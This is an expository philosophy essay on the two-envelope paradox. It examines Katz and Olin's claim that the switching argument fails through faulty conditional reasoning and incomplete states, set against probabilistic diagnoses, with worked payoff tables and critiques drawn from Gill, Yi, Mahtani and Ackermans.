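# Katz and Olin's "A Tale of Two Envelopes" and the limits of expected-value reasoning

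## The switching argument and the probabilistic diagnosis

The two-envelope paradox is a puzzle in probability and decision theory about choosing between two sealed envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. A short calculation seems to show that whoever holds one envelope should swap it for the other. That can't be right, because the same calculation then supports swapping back. The puzzle descends from one about neckties that the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik published in the 1940s. Two men bet on whose tie is cheaper, and the owner of the more expensive tie has to give it to the other man. Each reasons that he is as likely to win as to lose, and that a win would get him a tie worth more than his own, so the bet looks good to both. Gill's *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* (2021) traces the puzzle from neckties to wallets and then, in the late 1980s,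 to envelopes. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have been publishing rival solutions ever since.

Bernard Katz and Doris Olin hold in *A Tale of Two Envelopes* (2007) that the switching argument goes wrong before any question of probability comes up. They disagree with the best-known solution, which places the error in the probabilities.

### The argument for swapping

Call the envelopes A and B. A player picks A at random, leaves it unopened, and may now exchange it for B. The switching argument runs like this:

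1. Let x be the amount in A.
2. A is as likely to hold the smaller amount as the larger, so each possibility has probability 1/2.
3. If A holds the smaller amount, B holds 2x.
4. If A holds the larger amount, B holds x/2.
5. So B holds 2x with probability 1/2 and x/2 with probability 1/2.
6. The expected value of B is therefore 1/2 · 2x + 1/2 · x/2 = 1.25x.
7. Since 1.25x is more than x, the player should swap.

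The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. It is roughly the average payoff you would get if you took the same gamble many times.

The philosopher Terry Horgan collects several reasons why the conclusion is absurd. The player knows nothing about B that she doesn't also know about A, so she has no reason to prefer either envelope. If she swaps, she can call the amount in her new envelope x, repeat the seven steps and swap back, and so on without end. She could also have started by letting y be the amount in B, in which case the expected amount in A is 1.25y and she should keep A.

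### Two tables for one choice

Decision theorists usually lay such a choice out as a utility matrix, a table with a row for each option, a column for each possible state of the world, and the payoff of that option in that state where they cross. The states have to form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must obtain. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every dollar is worth the same to the player. Then the switching argument amounts to this table:

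| | A holds the smaller amount | A holds the larger amount | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | x | x | x |
| Swap for B | 2x | x/2 | 1.25x |

Now let t be the total in the two envelopes. The smaller amount is t/3 and the larger is 2t/3:

| | A holds the smaller amount | A holds the larger amount | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | t/3 | 2t/3 | t/2 |
| Swap for B | 2t/3 | t/3 | t/2 |

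The two tables have the same states and probabilities, but only the table in x gives a reason to swap. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, treats the letters as units of measurement. Learning which envelope holds more wouldn't change the total the player expects, so t has the same expected value in both columns and can serve as a common unit. But she would expect A to hold twice as much if she learned that it was the larger envelope as if she learned that it was the smaller, so x isn't worth the same in both columns.

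The table in t proves that swapping is pointless, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't show which of the seven steps is faulty. Gill insists that finding the fault is the whole problem. This is hard because the arithmetic of the table in x is sometimes correct. De Canson (2017), in *The Paradox of the Two Envelopes*, discusses a case that goes back to the philosopher James Cargile. Someone gives the player an envelope, then flips a fair coin and fills a second envelope with double the amount on heads and half of it on tails. A player with $2 should swap it for an even chance of $4 or $1. A diagnosis has to explain what is wrong with the switching argument without also rejecting the argument for swapping in Cargile's case.

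### The probabilistic diagnosis

In *The Two Envelope 'Paradox'*, Jackson, Menzies and Oppy (1994) assume that the world contains a limited amount of money. They reject step 5, denying that whatever amount A holds, B is equally likely to hold double or half that amount. Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004), in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, call this the most frequently cited solution for finite amounts.

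Clark and Shackel, in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, explain the reason in terms of pairs. Suppose the envelopes hold $2 and $4. Choosing at random makes A equally likely to hold either amount. Step 5 instead fixes A at $2 and treats B as equally likely to hold $4 or $1. These possibilities belong to different pairs, {$2, $4} and {$1, $2}, whose relative likelihood depends on how someone filled the envelopes, not on the random choice. And if there is a largest possible amount, a player who holds it is certain to lose by swapping.

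To see how the losses and gains work out, suppose the smaller amount is $1, $2 or $4, each with probability 1/3. A can then hold $1, $2, $4 or $8.

| A holds | Probability | B holds | Expected gain from swapping | Contribution to the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | $2 | +$1 | +1/6 |
| $2 | 1/3 | $1 or $4, equally likely | +$0.50 | +1/6 |
| $4 | 1/3 | $2 or $8, equally likely | +$1 | +1/3 |
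| $8 | 1/6 | $4 | −$4 | −2/3 |

The contributions sum to zero, and each envelope has an expected value of $3.50. The switching argument is correct for the $2 and $4 rows, where B is worth 1.25 times A on average. It understates the case for swapping at $1. It overstates the case only in the last row, where it gives B an average value of $10 but B holds $4.

A longer list of amounts only makes the error harder to see. With ten equally likely smaller amounts, from $1 to $512, a player who could look into A would have reason to swap nineteen times out of twenty. The other time she would hold $1,024, and the $512 she would lose by swapping exactly cancels the expected gains from all the other cases. Clark and Shackel prove the general result for any finite run of doubling amounts, whatever their probabilities. The gain from exchanging $4 for $8 has the same size and probability as the loss from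 exchanging $8 for $4, and the same is true of every other pair, so the overall expected gain from swapping is zero.

This diagnosis handles Cargile's coin case well. The coin is tossed after envelope A is filled, so whatever amount A holds, the other envelope does have a probability of 1/2 of holding double and 1/2 of holding half, and step 5 is true.

Step 5 also fails in the middle of the range. Gill takes a case in which the smaller amount may be any number between 1 and some large N, with the probability spread evenly. Any amount in A between 2 and N then has a 2/3 chance of being the smaller one. If A holds roughly $100, the smaller amount is either roughly $100 or roughly $50, and the second possibility is half as likely because it covers an interval half as wide. In this middle range B is worth 1.5 times A on average, so the switching argument understates the gain from swapping there.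 But swapping always loses when A holds more than N, and those losses cancel the advantage.

### Gill's theorem

Gill proves that if the probabilities of the possible amounts add up to 1, no way of filling the envelopes gives A a 1/2 probability of holding the larger amount whatever amount it contains, so the amount in A is never independent of whether A is the larger.

The proof is short when the expected values are finite. Given that A is the larger, the expected value of A is greater than that of B, since A exceeds B in every such case. But A and B are interchangeable, so the expected value of B given that A is the larger equals the expected value of A given that B is the larger. The expected value of A is therefore higher when A is the larger than when it is the smaller, so the amount in A is not independent of whether A is the larger. In the example above, these two expected values of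 A are $4.67 and $2.33. Where the expected values are infinite, Gill first maps the amounts into a bounded range with a function that preserves their order, such as the arctangent, and then applies the same proof.

So step 5 is false for at least some amounts, and this doesn't depend on a limit on the world's money. That improves on the 1994 argument. Chalmers had objected in *The Two-Envelope Paradox* that a practical limit on money doesn't answer a mathematical puzzle. But amounts without an upper limit raise a separate difficulty that the theorem doesn't remove.

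Gill does not conclude that step 5 is *the* mistake, because the player is averaging over two situations and it is unclear which average she wants. She may want the expected value of B given a particular amount in A. Then her payoffs of double and half are right, but her probabilities are wrong. For example, if A holds $8, the probability that B holds double is 0. Or she may want the expected value of B overall. Then the probabilities of 1/2 are right, but the payoffs are wrong, because the x in "2x" has to be the average of A when A is the smaller, $2.33, and the x in "x/2" has to be the average of A when it is the larger, $4.67. With these values, the expected value of B is 1/2 · $4.67 + 1/2 · $2.33 = $3.50, the same as for A. Gill observes that statisticians tend to assume she meant the first and philosophers the second. The wording of the argument doesn't settle which she meant, so one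 can say only that steps 5 and 6 don't fit together.

### Probabilities or payoffs?

Schwitzgebel and Dever, among others, take the overall average to be the target. Their later paper, *The Two Envelope Paradox and Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* (2008), traces the fallacy to an x whose expected value changes from one term of the sum to the next. They also think Jackson, Menzies and Oppy ask too much by requiring that double and half each have probability 1/2 for every possible value of x.

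Katz and Olin's best counterexample to the requirement is a wager on a coin and some cards. On heads, the player draws a card marked 0, 2 or 4 and wins half its number in dollars. On tails, she draws one marked 1 or 3 and wins its number plus two. If X is the number on the card, the wager's value is calculated as 1/2 · X/2 + 1/2 · (X + 2), or 0.75X + 1. The average card is 2 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the formula gives $2.50. Working through the cards one by one gives the same value. Yet the probability of heads is not 1/2 for any card, because an even number means heads and an odd number means tails. The calculation therefore violates the analogue of the 1994 requirement but still gives the correct value.

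I don't think that involves any trick, and it shows that the requirement fails as a general rule for using letters in such sums. The narrower claim still holds, because step 5 is still false when read as a statement about every amount A might hold.

De Canson goes further and denies that the probabilities are to blame. In the $1-to-$8 example, removing the cases in which A holds $1 or $8 leaves four equally likely cases, in which A holds $2 or $4 and B holds half or double that. Keeping A is then worth $3 and swapping is worth $3.75, which gives the paradoxical ratio of 1.25. When the two cases are restored, both options are worth $3.50. De Canson concludes that the mistake lies in which states the player considers. A defender of the probabilistic diagnosis can reply that leaving a case out is the same as giving it probability 0, and the reply looks fair for this example.

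The probabilistic diagnosis is less help with versions of the puzzle without probabilities. Gill's survey includes one by the logician Raymond Smullyan. If A holds x, a player who swaps will either gain x or lose x/2, so she stands to gain more than she stands to lose. But if the smaller amount is s, she will either gain s or lose s, so the possible gain and loss are equal. The payoffs in the two tables therefore conflict even before any probabilities are assigned. In *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum*, Spanos (2025) also blames the payoffs, arguing that x stands for two different unknown amounts.

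As Ackermans notes, Katz and Olin reject the probabilistic diagnosis. They too place the error in the reasoning behind the utility matrix. They distinguish two formulations of the switching argument, and argue that one derives its payoffs from faulty conditionals and the other uses an incomplete set of states. For this to be a rival diagnosis, they must show that the table in x is wrong as a table of payoffs, whatever probabilities go with it.

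## The first formulation: conditionals behind the payoffs

Steps 3 and 4 of the switching argument are conditionals, sentences of the form "if this, then that", and the bottom row of the table in x comes straight from them. Papineau (2008), in *On Hugh on Two Envelopes*, lists them as a premise in their own right. In Katz and Olin's first formulation the states are "A holds the smaller amount" and "A holds the larger amount". Filling in the whole table takes two conditionals:

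- If A holds the smaller amount, then A holds x and B holds 2x.
- If A holds the larger amount, then A holds x and B holds x/2.

Although x is defined as the amount in A, whether "A holds x" is too obvious to write down depends on what kind of term x is. Katz and Olin take x to stand for the particular sum that is actually in A, and for that same sum in every column. Philosophers call such a term a rigid designator. According to de Canson, who quotes the passage, Katz and Olin think comparisons of utility between different states would otherwise make no sense.

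### The fallacy

In their abstract, Katz and Olin call the conditionals "problematic" and the error "a fallacy of conditional reasoning". De Canson says they separate the standard puzzle from Cargile's coin case by appealing to causation, time or counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would have been true if things had gone differently. The following reconstruction of the fallacy fits both descriptions.

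Suppose A holds $10 and B holds $20, so that x is $10. On the second conditional, if A holds the larger amount, then A holds $10 and B holds $5. But the envelopes were filled with $10 and $20. Had the player picked the larger amount, she would be holding $20 and B would hold $10, so the conditional is wrong about both envelopes. If A holds $20 and B holds $10, the first conditional is wrong in the same way, since it implies that B would hold $40. Whichever envelope she has, one column of her table describes the actual situation and the other a situation that would not have come about.

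It follows by arithmetic that if A holds x and also holds the larger amount, B holds x/2. Since A does hold x, the player drops that clause and concludes that if A held the larger amount, B would hold x/2. This inference is faulty, though the error is easy to miss. Suppose a fridge has six eggs in it and Sam has eaten none today. If there are six eggs now and Sam has eaten two today, there were eight this morning. It doesn't follow that if Sam had eaten two, there would have been eight this morning. There would have been six this morning and four now. In both cases, the reasoner takes a fact from the actual world, such as the six eggs now in the fridge, and holds it fixed under a supposition that would change it.

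In Cargile's case the fact does carry over. Someone put $10 in A, then tossed a coin and put $20 in B. If A had held the larger amount, it would have been because the coin fell the other way, and A would still have held $10 while B held $5. So this diagnosis rejects the standard argument but not Cargile's, as a good diagnosis should, without using probabilities.

De Canson objects that the contrast has nothing to do with causation, counterfactuals or time, because it makes no difference to the player whether someone tosses the coin before or after she enters the room. The objection is right about time, but it doesn't undermine the counterfactual contrast, since only B's contents depend on the coin, no matter when she arrives.

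### Smullyan's version

If the error comes before probability enters the argument, the same diagnosis should work on Smullyan's version of the puzzle, which doesn't involve probability. Smullyan's first proposition is that the amount the player will gain, if she gains, is greater than the amount she will lose, if she loses. The second is that the two amounts are equal.

Suppose A contains $10 and B contains $20. According to the argument for the first proposition, she would gain $10 or lose $5 by swapping. On the reconstruction above, the $5 is a mistake, because if she had held the larger amount, she would have lost $10 by swapping. The second proposition is therefore true, and the first is not.

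Chase reaches the same verdict in *The non-probabilistic two envelope paradox*. According to Yi's *The Two-envelope Paradox With No Probability*, Chase argues that the player can't both gain and lose, so the antecedent (the "if" part) of at least one of the two conditionals is contrary to fact. Nobody knows which one, so Chase reads both as counterfactuals.

In some accounts of the puzzle, Katz and Olin are on Chase's side, but the evidence is indirect. They mention neither Chase nor Smullyan in their abstract, and one could find a fallacy here using any of several theories of conditionals. De Canson's remark about counterfactuals makes the grouping plausible, but it doesn't show that Katz and Olin think Smullyan's second proposition is true.

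Langtry (2004), in *The Classical and Maximin Versions of the Two-Envelope Paradox*, constructs another version without probabilities, this time with a decision in it. The player follows the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In the table in x, the worst she can get is x by keeping A and x/2 by swapping, so she should keep A. If she lets y be the amount in B, the same reasoning leads her to swap. If she works with the total t, the worst outcome is t/3 either way. Averaging the payoffs in the table in x led the player to swap, and applying maximin to them leads her to keep A. Neither is a good reason to choose, so the problem with the table remains even when she doesn't multiply by 1/2.

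### Yi's objections

Yi doesn't accept that the conditionals have to be counterfactuals. Two indicative conditionals, which concern what is the case if something is so rather than what would have been the case, can also have antecedents that exclude each other. Someone who sees six eggs in the fridge can rightly say that if Sam *ate* two today, there *were* eight this morning, and that if Sam ate none, there were six.

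Read as indicatives, the conditionals behave strangely. Take $10 in A and $20 in B again. Yi argues that both of these are true:

- If A has more than B, the difference between them is $5.
- If A has more than B, the difference between them is $10.

The first holds because A has $10, so B has $5 if A has more. The second holds because the difference is in fact $10 and stays the same whichever envelope has more. So no single amount is the difference if A has more, and no single amount is what the player will lose if she loses. Both of Smullyan's propositions assume there is such an amount, so Yi rejects both. The arguments for them are sound until the last step, which goes from "if she loses, she loses $5" to "the amount she will lose, if she loses, is $5".

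This commits Yi to saying that the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Robert Stalnaker were wrong about indicative conditionals. Both held that "if P, then Q" and "if P, then not Q" are incompatible whenever P is possible. Students of logic learn an account on which any conditional with a false antecedent is true, so a conditional that puts the difference at $7 would be true as well. Yi's argument relies only on rules of inference that nearly everybody accepts, not on that account.

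Ramsey's own test offers a less drastic view. On this test, you decide whether to accept a conditional by adding its antecedent to what you already know and seeing whether the consequent follows. Someone who has looked in A and seen $10 should accept the $5 conditional, while someone who knows only that the envelopes differ by $10 should accept the $10 one. Someone who knows both facts and is told that A has more has to give something up, because keeping both would mean B is empty. The player in the puzzle knows neither fact. So whether both indicatives are true, as Yi thinks, or each is acceptable only to a person with the right information, they don't give her a single number to write in the cell.

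Yi finds the same trouble in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a perfect predictor. In this version, box B holds $10, and box A holds $100 if the player is going to take only A and nothing if she is going to take both. Suppose she is going to take both. Then "If she takes only A, she gains $100" is true because the predictor is never wrong, and "If she takes only A, she gains nothing" is also true because A is empty. Yi concludes that the truth of an indicative conditional isn't enough to make its consequent the result of a choice.

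Counterfactuals do exclude each other in the way Ramsey and Stalnaker wanted, and Yi accepts this. But which counterfactual is true depends on how the money got into the envelopes. Yi describes three procedures that all end with $10 in A and $20 in B:

| How someone filled the envelopes | If A had held more, the difference would have been |
|---|---|
| A gets $10; a coin puts $5 or $20 in B | $5 |
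| The pair is $10 and $20; a coin decides which envelope gets which | $10 |
| One coin puts $10 or $40 in A; another puts $5 or $20 in B | No single amount: it might have been $5 or $20 |

Chase's reading gives the right answer only for the second row. A defender could reply that Smullyan's player chooses after the envelopes have been filled, so if she had held the larger amount, it would have been because she had picked the other envelope. Yi answers with a player who was always going to pick A. Suppose the coin determined the amount in B, as in the first row. Then if she had stood to lose by swapping, it would have been because B held $5.

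In the usual puzzle she picks at random, which rules that player out. But random choice doesn't settle what would have happened if she had held the larger amount. Suppose someone put $10 in a red envelope and tossed a coin to decide whether to put $5 or $20 in a blue one. The blue envelope got $20, and the player, who doesn't know which colour the coin decided, picked red. If she had held the larger amount, would she have picked blue, or would the coin have fallen the other way? Either would have required only one chance event to turn out differently. She would have lost $10 by swapping in the first case and $5 in the second. Yet she clearly has no reason to prefer either envelope, since each has an expected value of $11.25.

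This is more awkward for Chase than for Katz and Olin, because Chase needs Smullyan's second proposition to be true. Katz and Olin need only deny that the player is entitled to use the conditionals in the table.

A player who looks in her envelope is a problem for both. In the earlier example, the smaller amount is $1, $2 or $4 with equal probability. If she opens A and finds $2, B is equally likely to hold $1 or $4, and she should swap. Suppose B in fact holds $4. On Chase's reading, if A had held the larger amount, it would have held $4 and B $2. So "if A held the larger amount, B would hold $1" is false, but $1 is still the correct payoff to enter in that column. A payoff therefore can't be disqualified just because the counterfactual is false.

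The payoffs follow without any further conditional if the states include the $2, as in "A holds $2 and B holds $1" and "A holds $2 and B holds $4". This change is reasonable, but it abandons the first formulation, whose states specify only which envelope holds the larger amount.

### Letting x vary

Schwitzgebel and Dever avoid all this by treating x as a random variable, a quantity that may take different values in different cases. In the last example, it is $1 in some cases and $8 in others. The conditionals behind the table then become trivial, since they mean only that B holds half of whatever A holds if A is the larger and double if A is the smaller. They are true on any theory of conditionals, so the mistake must lie in how the player then uses the payoffs.

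Schwitzgebel and Dever's most helpful comparison uses an envelope that holds $1, $2, $10 or $20, each equally likely. One wager pays double the contents if they are $1 or $2, and just the contents if they are $10 or $20. A second wager does the opposite. They calculate that the first is worth $9 and the second $15.75. Yet if x stands for the contents, each wager pays x or 2x with equal probability, so both seem to be worth 1.5x. That calculation overlooks that x averages only $1.50 when the first wager doubles it, but $15 when the second does.

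So Katz and Olin require a letter to have the same expected value in every column. They also require each payoff to be a linear function of the letter, meaning a fixed multiple of it plus a constant. If an option pays mx + b in some column, that column contributes its probability times (m times the average of x *in that column*, plus b) to the option's expected value. When the column averages are all equal, that one number can replace x throughout, and the player can treat the letter as a constant in her algebra. Linearity matters because replacing x with its average can give the wrong result when a payoff depends on, say, the square of x. An even chance of $0 or $20 averages $10, but the squares of those amounts average 200 rather than 100.

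In the $1-to-$8 example, the envelope table that uses t passes because t averages $7 in both columns. The table that uses x fails, since x averages $2.33 in one column and $4.67 in the other, as in Gill's correction.

Cargile's case satisfies the rule, because the coin has no bearing on what is in A. Even in such a case, the player can go wrong by choosing the wrong variable. Schwitzgebel and Dever imagine someone who may keep the money in an envelope or stake it on a coin that doubles it on heads and halves it on tails. If she lets X be what she would get by betting, then declining pays X/2 on heads and 2X on tails, so declining looks 1.25 times as good as betting. But X is on average four times as large on heads as on tails, so the rule excludes this calculation and allows the correct one.

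In her 2024 book *The Objects of Credence*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani similarly proposes that the player should describe each outcome so that she expects it to have the same value under every event. Mahtani calls the switching table "defective" because "the amount in my envelope" doesn't meet this condition. Fusco (2024), who quotes the proposal in *Diagonal decision theory*, would keep the description but evaluate it separately in each state. "The envelope I actually have" is worth the smaller amount in one state and twice that in the other. The other envelope has the same two values with the states reversed, so each envelope has an expected value of 1.5 times the smaller amount.

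Ackermans shows what is true in the switching argument by restating it in ratios. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, then B divided by A is either 2 or 1/2, and the average of the two is 1.25. But A divided by B also averages 1.25, so each envelope is on average 1.25 times the other, even though neither is worth more on average. The mistake is the rule of taking B whenever the average ratio of B to A is above 1. The player should instead divide the average of B by the average of A, which gives $15/$15, or 1.

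Dividing by the total instead does no harm, since it gives the thirds of the table in t, and both envelopes average 1/2. (One of Ackermans's tables has these fractions in the wrong columns, though the text gives them correctly and the averages are unaffected.)

Ackermans amends Mahtani's rule to explain why one divisor works and the other doesn't. The original rule has two weaknesses. Whether a letter passes depends on how the player divides up the possibilities, and every letter passes in a table with only one column. The letter x also passes if its expected value is infinite in both columns. The amended condition, ratio commensurability, applies to a unit Z by which the player divides both payoffs. She must be able to divide the possibilities into columns so that both ratios are constant within each column and Z has the same finite, non-zero expected value in every column.

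The proof is short. If Z has expected value z in every column, an option's expected value is z times its expected ratio to Z, so for sums of money the option with the higher expected ratio also has the higher expected value. A doesn't work as the unit however the player draws the columns. With one column, the ratio of B to A isn't constant, and with two, the expected value of A differs between them.

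All this counts against Katz and Olin's reason for insisting that x name one particular sum. In Schwitzgebel and Dever's wager on a coin and some cards, x stands for different numbers on different draws, yet using it to compare utilities makes sense and gives the right values. De Canson argues for the same conclusion with an example about a missing chocolate bar, in which "the culprit" refers to a sister in one state and a friend in the other. That example is weaker because "the culprit" helps describe the states but never appears in the payoffs.

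Smullyan's version doesn't use expected values, so the rule about them can't be applied to it directly. A cruder observation can partly take its place. If the pair is $10 and $20, then x is $10 when the player gains x and $20 when she loses x/2, so she gains or loses $10. But this takes the pair as fixed. If A was always going to hold $10 and a coin toss decided whether B got $5 or $20, x is $10 in both cases and she stands to gain more than she stands to lose. Yi is right that, however one reads x, neither proposition follows from Smullyan's description, because it doesn't say how the envelopes were filled.

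In the switching argument, "let x be the amount in A" can be read in two ways. If x is the actual amount, Katz and Olin can object to the payoffs without appealing to probabilities. If x varies with the contents of A, every payoff in the table is correct, and the player's only mistake is averaging them.

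## The fixed-sum formulation: do the states cover every possibility?

A player who wants a letter to stand for the sum actually in A can avoid the faulty conditionals by writing the payoffs into the states. This gives Katz and Olin's second formulation, the fixed-sum formulation. Tyler (2014), in *The Two-Envelope Problem*, quotes the passage that introduces it, in which they describe the states by what one of the envelopes actually contains. Let n be the sum actually in A:

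| | A holds n and B holds 2n | A holds n and B holds n/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | n | n |
| Swap for B | 2n | n/2 |

Filling in this table requires no conditional, because each column heading already gives both amounts. If each column has probability 1/2, keeping A is worth n and swapping is worth 1.25n, as before. To show that this argument also fails before probabilities come in, Katz and Olin have to find fault with the states themselves. They hold that the two states don't exhaust the possibilities and so aren't a partition.

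### What the states leave out

The diagnosis depends on singular propositions, which are about a particular object or number itself, however anyone describes it. Suppose a shelf holds eight books. The singular proposition that it holds *that many* is the proposition that it holds eight. Someone who hasn't counted the books doesn't know this, though she does know that the shelf holds as many books as it holds.

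Katz and Olin say in their abstract that the "epistemic status" of certain singular propositions matters here, meaning whether the player is in a position to know them. Their argument is probably something like this. Suppose A holds $5. Then n is $5, and "A holds n" is the proposition that A holds $5. Both states include that proposition, so if they covered every possibility, the player could be sure, without opening A, that it holds $5. But she can't be sure, because for all she knows A holds $10 or $40, and her table has no column for either.

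De Canson reports a more specific point from the paper, that "B holds n" is consistent with everything the player knows but true in neither state. If A holds $5, B holds $10 in one state and $2.50 in the other. Yet the player has exactly as much reason to think that B holds $5 as to think that A does.

The $1-to-$8 example, with three possible pairs and so six equally likely cases, shows how much this omission matters. If A holds $4, the fixed-sum table includes only the two cases with $4 in A, where B holds $8 or $2 and averages $5. Adding the two cases in which B holds $4 and A holds $8 or $2 makes each envelope average $4.50 over the four cases, so there is no longer a reason to swap.

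But the list of four is still incomplete, since it omits the two cases with $1 and $2. Adding the mirror image of each case is what removed the bias. De Canson gives a similar diagnosis, based on the rule that any amount the player thinks might be in A might also be in B. The fixed-sum table breaks this rule.

De Canson agrees with Katz and Olin that the two states aren't exhaustive, but doesn't blame the rigid designator. A table from Horgan's *The Two‐Envelope Paradox, Nonstandard Expected Utility, and the Intensionality of Probability* (2000) supports the second point. Horgan calls the larger of the two actual sums Heidi and the smaller Lois. In one column A holds Heidi and B holds half of Heidi, and in the other A holds Lois and B holds twice Lois. Both names are rigid, but if the envelopes contain $10 and $5, keeping and swapping each have an expected value of $7.50, so the table gives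 no reason to swap.

De Canson's rule isn't enough by itself, though, even together with the requirement that each envelope be equally likely to hold more. Take these four cases:

| A holds | B holds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 10% |
| $2 | $1 | 40% |
| $2 | $4 | 40% |
| $4 | $2 | 10% |

Either envelope can contain any of the amounts, and A contains the larger amount half the time. But A averages $2.10 and B averages $2.40, so a player holding A should swap. Picking an envelope at random rules out this kind of example, because it makes each pair of amounts as likely as the same pair with the envelopes reversed. This symmetry is a fact about probabilities, so the choice of states can't explain everything.

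### Are the probabilities of 1/2 at fault?

Katz and Olin deny that the error lies in the probabilities, and the wager on a coin and some cards gives them some support. Hoffmann (2022), in *Rationality applied*, quotes them as saying that expected values require epistemic probability, which depends on what the person choosing knows. The player knows nothing that makes A more likely to be the larger envelope than the smaller.

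Hoffmann makes a similar point against Jackson, Menzies and Oppy. If a fair coin decides which envelope the player takes, she has a 1/2 chance of taking the larger sum, and limits on the world's money supply seem irrelevant to that chance.

They can accept all of this, but they deny that the chance stays at 1/2 for each amount A might hold. Hoffmann quotes an example from the philosophers Graham Priest and Greg Restall that shows the difference. Suppose the player opens A and finds $10. If the only possible pair was $5 and $10, B certainly holds $5; if it was $10 and $20, B certainly holds $20. In both cases, she began with a 1/2 chance of picking the larger envelope.

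De Canson tries to defend the probabilities with a weaker claim, that *if* B might hold either half or double a given amount in A, the two are equally likely. De Canson thinks this follows from the description of the puzzle, but it doesn't. Suppose the smaller amount is $1 with probability 2/3 and $2 with probability 1/3. If A holds $2, B is twice as likely to hold $1 as $4, so B is worth $2 on average.

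Ackermans gives the best defence of the 1/2, taking each state to be about the sum in A, whatever that sum is. The probability that B holds double that sum is the probability that B holds more than A, which is 1/2. Averaging over the possible sums, weighted by how likely each is, gives the same answer. In the $1-to-$8 example, the probability that B holds double is 1 if A holds $1, 1/2 if A holds $2 or $4, and 0 if A holds $8. The weighted average is 1/2.

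According to Ackermans, Horgan also disputes the probabilistic diagnosis. The "intensionality of probability" in Horgan's title is the idea that something's probability can depend on how one describes it. Horgan's solution relies on a kind of expected utility, which the paper calls nonstandard, and on a principle about when this kind of utility should guide a choice. Horgan later admitted in *The two envelope paradox and the foundations of rational decision theory* that the principle was inadequate in several respects.

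Ackermans's defence of the 1/2 probability creates a problem for Katz and Olin. If A holds $4 and the states are singular propositions about $4, each state has a probability of only 1/6, because A is unlikely to hold $4. The probability is 1/2 only if n means "the sum in A, whatever it is", but then the player can be certain that one of the two states obtains.

### The sum in A, whatever it is

This is the most serious objection to the second diagnosis. The player isn't sure that A holds $5, but she is sure that A holds n, whatever amount that is, and that B holds either 2n or n/2. Katz and Olin can find a missing possibility only by replacing "n" with "$5", and she doesn't know that the two are equal.

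Mahtani's work on credence, or degree of belief, supports the objection. *Replies to commentators* (Mahtani 2024) describes Tom, who knows George Orwell as a famous author and Eric Blair as a customer in a café. Because Tom doesn't know that they are the same man, he can be certain that Orwell is a famous author and doubt that Blair is. Mahtani calls the objects of credence "opaque" because someone's confidence can depend on which name is used for the same person. Ackermans applies this to the envelopes, arguing that the player can be certain that one of the two states obtains and still think it very unlikely that A holds $5 and B holds $10 or $2.50.

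Katz and Olin's argument would work if credences were about the numbers themselves. It would then make no difference whether the player thought of the sum as n or as $5. On Mahtani's view, replacing one with the other is a mistake.

Katz and Olin might answer that the player doesn't know which sum "n" names, so she can't be certain of anything about it. Against Fusco, Mahtani writes that someone can know what "the envelope I actually have" refers to, because it is the one in their hand, even if they don't know how much money is in it or how much it weighs. The point also works here, since the player seems to understand "n" in much the same way. The name being rigid doesn't change this, because "Heidi" is rigid too, and the player can be certain that Heidi is twice Lois without knowing either amount.

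Another possible reply is that only some descriptions can properly be used to list possibilities. Horgan distinguishes canonical ways of specifying a quantity, such as numerals, from non-canonical ones, such as "x" or "the amount in my envelope". If a proper list of states had to use canonical terms, the fixed-sum table would be incomplete after all. De Canson doubts that anyone can draw this line. "Seventeen" and "dix-sept" should both count as canonical, yet someone who speaks no French won't know that they name the same number.

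A stricter rule about descriptions would also exclude tables that give the right answer. Suppose the envelopes hold $12 between them and t names that total. "A holds t/3" is then the singular proposition that A holds $4, and the table in t has no column for totals of $3 or $6. Its states are as incomplete as those of the fixed-sum table, yet it correctly gives no reason to swap. Cargile's coin case raises the same difficulty if the player hasn't looked in A. She can't be sure that A holds the particular sum it does, so Katz and Olin's objection also applies to her table, even though she should swap.

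They could fairly reply that a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but they would still have to explain why leaving out possibilities misleads the player in one table and not in the other two.

### Which uncertainty can the player ignore?

Ackermans offers an explanation that doesn't require the states to be incomplete. A sample space is the set of possibilities among which a person divides her probability, and Ackermans calls it impoverished if it leaves out some of her uncertainty. The fixed-sum table is impoverished because it represents the player's doubt about whether B holds double or half, but not her doubt about how large n is. On this view, the probabilities of 1/2 are right and B is worth 1.25n on average within the table, but it is a mistake to take this as a reason to swap.

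Impoverished sample spaces are often harmless. Ackermans gives the example of someone who doesn't know who the President of the European Commission is. "The President is a woman" and "the President is not a woman" still cover every possibility. This person can ignore who the President is when deciding only whether to begin a letter with "Madam", but not when deciding what language to write in.

In the envelope puzzle, the size of n matters because it tells the player something about which envelope is the larger. Ackermans supposes that A may hold anything from $1 to $200. With $1 in A she should swap, but she would gain only $1. With $200 she should keep A, because swapping would cost her $100. The fixed-sum table uses the same n for the gain and the loss, so it hides the fact that the losses come when A holds a lot. (Ackermans then writes that swapping has a negative expected gain for most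 amounts, which is the wrong way round, as the $1-to-$8 example showed.)

Ackermans gives a condition under which it is safe to pretend that an unknown quantity has one fixed value. In each column, the payoffs in the simplified table must equal the true average payoffs multiplied by some constant, and that constant has to be the same throughout the table. With the numbers from the $1-to-$8 example:

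| | A holds the smaller amount | A holds the larger amount |
|---|---|---|
| True average of A | $2.33 | $4.67 |
| True average of B | $4.67 | $2.33 |
| A, with its own sum held fixed | n | n |
| B, with the sum in A held fixed | 2n | n/2 |
| A, with the total held fixed | t/3 | 2t/3 |
| B, with the total held fixed | 2t/3 | t/3 |

A total of $7 gives the four true averages exactly, even though no possible pair adds up to $7. Any other total multiplies all four by the same number, which can't change which option is better. No choice of n gives the true averages, because the true average of A doubles from the first column to the second while n stays the same, and the true average of B halves while the table using n divides it by four.

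We can also see more directly why fixing the total is harmless. Whether the total is $3, $6 or $12, the player is equally likely to gain or lose a third of it by swapping. Learning the total would give her no reason to prefer either envelope, so she can ignore her uncertainty about it. But learning n could change what she should do, because she should swap if A holds $4 and keep A if it holds $8.

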